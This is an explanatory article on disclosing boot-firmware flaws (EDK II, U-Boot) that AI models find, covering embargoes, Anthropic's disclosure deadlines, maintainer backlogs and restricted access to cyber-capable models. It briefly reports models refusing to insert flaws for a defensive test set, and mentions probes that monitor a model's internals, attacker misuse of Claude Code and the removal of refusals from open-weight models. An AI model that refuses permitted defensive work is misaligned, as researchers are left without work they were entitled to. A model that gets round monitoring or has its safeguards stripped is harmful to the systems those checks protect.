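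Akamai advises security companies to "protect first, publish second". They should send out detection rules and virtual patches (filters that block an attack before the software itself has a fix), warn their customers privately, and hold their blog posts until the official advisory appears.

Akamai also compares the case to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. In 2014 a handful of companies received early notice of it and then advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributions were unprepared. Early notice can therefore give companies a commercial advantage.

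The advice is harder to follow for boot code. A machine that is starting over a network has no security software running yet, so another device on the network has to recognise or block the attack. That device can't help if the attacker can reach the target without going through it. Firmware suppliers also sell mostly to device makers, which would have to pass a private warning on to their own customers. The warning could still be useful well before new firmware is ready, because many owners can turn off network booting.

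### Arguments for less secrecy

EDK II's maintainers now doubt that keeping a flaw secret helps much when someone else can easily find it with AI. Google's November account, whose title refers to "the new reality of firmware embargoes", also draws lessons from the case.

The maintainers' argument depends on an uncertain rate of rediscovery. It also leaves out another benefit of an embargo, which is that vendors can have updates ready when the flaw is disclosed, even if secrecy doesn't stop every attacker. That benefit is small if vendors wait for the public advisory before they start work.

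Some researchers publish flaws without coordinating first. Hackaday describes how Erica Windisch of Cyberdione Labs did this with several flaws in Tailscale, which companies use to build private networks. The researchers argued that "infrastructure is vulnerable today" and that publicising the flaws quickly would get them fixed sooner. This argument is stronger when owners can protect themselves without a fix. Tailscale users could change some settings, and owners of servers with the EDK II flaw could turn off network booting if they didn't need it. A data centre that installs all its servers over the network can't turn it off, so early publication could put it at greater risk.

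U-Boot's maintainer also preferred openness when Microsoft reported its findings in 2025. Developers could discuss and fix the flaws quickly, but manufacturers still had to update their own copies of U-Boot.

After its 2025 audit, Microsoft argued for sharing findings so that defenders benefit first. It also described its prompts, which other maintainers could adapt to look for similar mistakes in their own code. Attackers could also use them to find flaws to exploit. Sharing helps defenders only if they act on the information before attackers do, and with boot code they still have to get the fix onto machines.

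### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic has decided to reduce the time it keeps flaws private. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new targets for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027:

| Situation | Target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Publish after 30 days |
| Lower severity | Publish after 45 days |
| A maintainer is making progress and asks for more time | Up to 14 extra days |
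| Attackers are already using the flaw | Publish after 7 days, with up to 7 extra |
| A maintainer does not reply | Contact an outside coordinator after 15 days |

Anthropic generally plans to wait 30 days after a patch before it releases full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic may publish sooner. Its earlier policy gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. In October 2026, Anthropic waited 45 days after patches before it published details of flaws in browsers and operating systems, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026).

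Under the new targets, the disclosure date for the EDK II flaw would have been roughly the same as it was after the leak. A 30-day target, counted from Anthropic's discovery in early September, would have fallen in early October, and an extension could have moved it to the second half of the month. TianoCore published on October 22. The finders had agreed on a date in January, which was already more than 90 days after Anthropic's discovery.

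Boot flaws may often be exceptions, however. Anthropic can extend a deadline if a fix is exceptionally complex, and can hold back technical details for longer if a patch is hard to deploy or affects an unusually large number of systems, both of which fit a flaw in EDK II. Anthropic's new targets will make little difference to boot code if it applies these exceptions to most firmware flaws, but if it applies them rarely, the public will often learn of a boot flaw months before most devices have a fix.

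### A U-Boot flaw that Mythos Preview found

One U-Boot flaw shows how disclosure can work when the maintainers respond quickly. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89 · uboot* describes a memory error in the part of U-Boot that loads UEFI programs. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found the error, and Calif, an outside security firm, checked it and reported it to the project. Both the model and Calif rated its severity as high.

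| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March 30 | The finding enters Anthropic's tracking system | – |
| May 8 | Calif reports it to U-Boot | 39 |
| May 9 | A maintainer acknowledges it | 1 |
| June 6 | U-Boot releases a patch | 28 |
| August 17 | Anthropic publishes the finding | 72 |

The finding took longer to reach U-Boot than U-Boot took to fix the flaw. The project would have met Anthropic's new 30-day target with one day to spare. From June 6, anyone could compare the old and new code, so Anthropic's silence for a further 72 days gave only partial protection. Device makers had to notice and merge the patch during that time, and Anthropic's dates don't show how many did.

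Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are out, anyone can check that they match the hash. Anthropic recorded the hash for the U-Boot flaw on May 8. If other finders did the same, researchers could compare the dates and get a much better estimate of how often two parties find the same flaw independently.

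### More reports than maintainers can handle

Finding flaws with AI is now often faster than checking and fixing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its search of open-source software, which covered 680 projects by November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
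| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, leaving a large backlog. They may still patch the rest, since patches take time and many of the reports may have been recent.

Human review also limits how fast Anthropic can report flaws. Six outside firms try to reproduce the findings, assess their severity and write reports. Anthropic says that it and these firms have confirmed many flaws they haven't yet had the capacity to report. More computing power would produce more candidate flaws, but it wouldn't directly give reviewers or maintainers more time.

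The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same independent check, and warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Receiving them this way may be quickest for a project with plenty of experienced staff, but a volunteer running a project alone could easily lose their free time to sorting reports.

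Duplicate reports can add to the work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's study of known logic bugs also found 316 other bugs in the same projects. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, about 60%. The researchers had deliberately used older versions of the code, so the share would probably be lower in a search of current code. Someone still has to check each finding against the project's history, and the researchers used a language model for this.

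Anthropic's policy gives maintainers some protection. The company labels reports that come from AI, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them a large number of findings. The agreed pace does not apply to flaws that attackers are already using.

Some projects have begun to set their own rules. Coreboot is an open-source replacement for the firmware that device makers supply. Phoronix's *Coreboot 26.09 Released With Framework Laptop 12 Support, AI Review Comment Policy* reports that AI agents must mark every comment as AI-generated, and that they may comment on code under review but may not raise top-level issues. The ban on top-level issues should keep AI comments tied to a change someone is already working on. The policy covers code review, so it doesn't settle how coreboot will handle a security report that a model helped to write.

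### Whether AI-written fixes help

Anthropic tries to include a possible patch with its reports when it has the source code. A patch can save a maintainer considerable time, particularly if it comes with tests and versions for older releases, as Anthropic's fix for the EDK II flaw did. It can also make the report easier to understand by showing exactly what the suspected flaw is.

A maintainer still has to take responsibility for the change and decide whether it fixes the whole problem, whether it breaks equipment that relied on the old behaviour, and whether it suits the rest of the code. For boot code, this may require testing on several kinds of hardware. A model can write a patch for NetworkPkg, but the package has no designated maintainer who knows it well and regularly reviews its changes.

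For a simple flaw, writing the patch may be the easy part. If a device maker needs weeks to test and sign new firmware, a model that writes the patch in a minute saves little of the total time.

AI may help maintainers more if it finds mistakes before they enter the code. Anthropic recommends that developers scan each change when they propose it, according to IT-Administrator, and has released an extension to its coding tool to do this. At that point the author still remembers the code, and no device contains the flaw yet. Scanning changes could prevent new boot flaws, but it doesn't clear the backlog of flaws in code that is ten or twenty years old.

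### Who can use the most capable models

AI developers also try to give defenders an advantage by limiting access to their best models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it held the model back to give companies and institutions time to prepare, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*. At the time, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic provided access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

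Anthropic has since expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which offers security professionals Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, as IT-Administrator and Mynavi News reported in the autumn. A firmware researcher accepted into the program can use a newer Mythos model than the one that found the U-Boot flaw. The internal research model that found the EDK II flaw remains unreleased.

OpenAI also restricts access to the cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, as described in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. A researcher without that access can't rely on Astra for advanced work such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

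Much firmware research doesn't need such access. The models in the Mjolnir tests rarely refused to look for flaws. But they often refused to insert new flaws for a better test set, so a limit meant to stop harmful work also made it harder to measure how well defensive tools perform.

This conflict is hard to avoid because defenders and attackers make similar requests. To confirm that a patch works, a GRUB2 maintainer may ask for a small disk image that triggers an overflow. An attacker may ask for the same image as the first step towards an exploit. The request alone is often not enough to distinguish them, so developers also consider who the user is and what else they have asked for.

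According to SC Media, Anthropic checks for signs of harmful cyber work using probes that monitor a model's internal activity while it writes a response. Anthropic said it might also block suspicious traffic in real time, and admitted that this "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

Such controls don't keep out every attacker. Anthropic had earlier reported that suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, its coding tool, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still look for misuse and close accounts, but not if attackers can run an equally good model themselves.

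### How much time the limits buy

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw access, and users can often remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Restrictions on the best commercial models therefore give defenders extra time only until open-weight models catch up.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most capable models on cyber tasks. Anthropic estimated that critical UEFI fixes would take six to 12 months or more to arrive.

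To compare these periods, suppose that defenders find a flaw as soon as the best restricted model is capable of it, and that an open-weight model can find it once it has caught up. The time a machine remains exposed to attackers with the open-weight model is then:

exposure = time until the machine has the fix − lag of the open-weight model

If the result is negative, the fix arrives first and there is no exposure.

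| Time until the machine has the fix | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

A four-month lag is plenty for software that updates within a month, but at best it covers only the faster firmware updates. A machine that never receives a fix gets no lasting protection, however tightly developers restrict their models.

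The calculation also favors defenders by assuming they find a flaw as soon as a model could, which they rarely do. Google found the EDK II flaw in May 2026. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind Google's system, they could have matched it between September and December, before the planned disclosure in January and before many servers had a fix.

But the lag is an average over many cyber tasks, so we can't infer from it whether either open-weight model could find this flaw. Attackers would also have to choose NetworkPkg, pay for the search and recognise a real finding among the false ones. In the earlier tests, even good models missed many flaws in a single run. Some attackers might therefore need much longer than seven months.

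The limits are still useful for firmware because even a few months let defenders start slow repairs sooner. Shortening the repair time would add to that benefit. In the example with a four-month lag, cutting the repair time from 12 months to six reduces the exposure from eight months to two, while keeping open-weight models another three months behind would reduce it only to five.

### Small defenders

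Restrictions can also exclude people who need the models for defence. The first partners in Project Glasswing were mostly large companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and NVIDIA, along with the Linux Foundation, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities*. Several make or maintain firmware, but the list doesn't include AMI, Insyde or Phoenix, which supply firmware to many computer brands, or any small maker of embedded devices.

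Restricting access to capable models could widen the gap between large companies and small ones, which already have fewer security staff. A small manufacturer might have one engineer who maintains its copy of U-Boot among other duties. That engineer could benefit from a capable model more than a specialist team at Google would, but may have less time to apply for access and less proof of working in security.

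Cost is another barrier. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs that searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws. The run that found a 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A large company could easily afford that total, but it could be too much for a volunteer project or a maker of cheap routers, even if the developer granted access to the model.

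Trusted-access programmes are meant to address part of this problem by letting a developer give advanced capabilities to people it has verified while withholding them from anonymous users. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic argues that defenders need powerful models because anyone can now develop exploits like those in its October report without human help. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The claim is also hard to reconcile with strict limits on access, because if attackers can already do this work, keeping out a legitimate small defender achieves little.

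Defenders can also benefit without using the model. The Linux Foundation's place in Glasswing gives open-source developers some representation, and Anthropic itself searches hundreds of open-source projects. After Mythos Preview found the U-Boot flaw, every manufacturer that uses U-Boot could take the resulting patch for free.

This helps much less with the code that manufacturers write themselves. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers closed-source software only if Anthropic is authorised to examine it. A small company that adds its own drivers to U-Boot can use fixes from the public project, but it can have a restricted model check those drivers only if it has access to the model or an agreement with someone who does.
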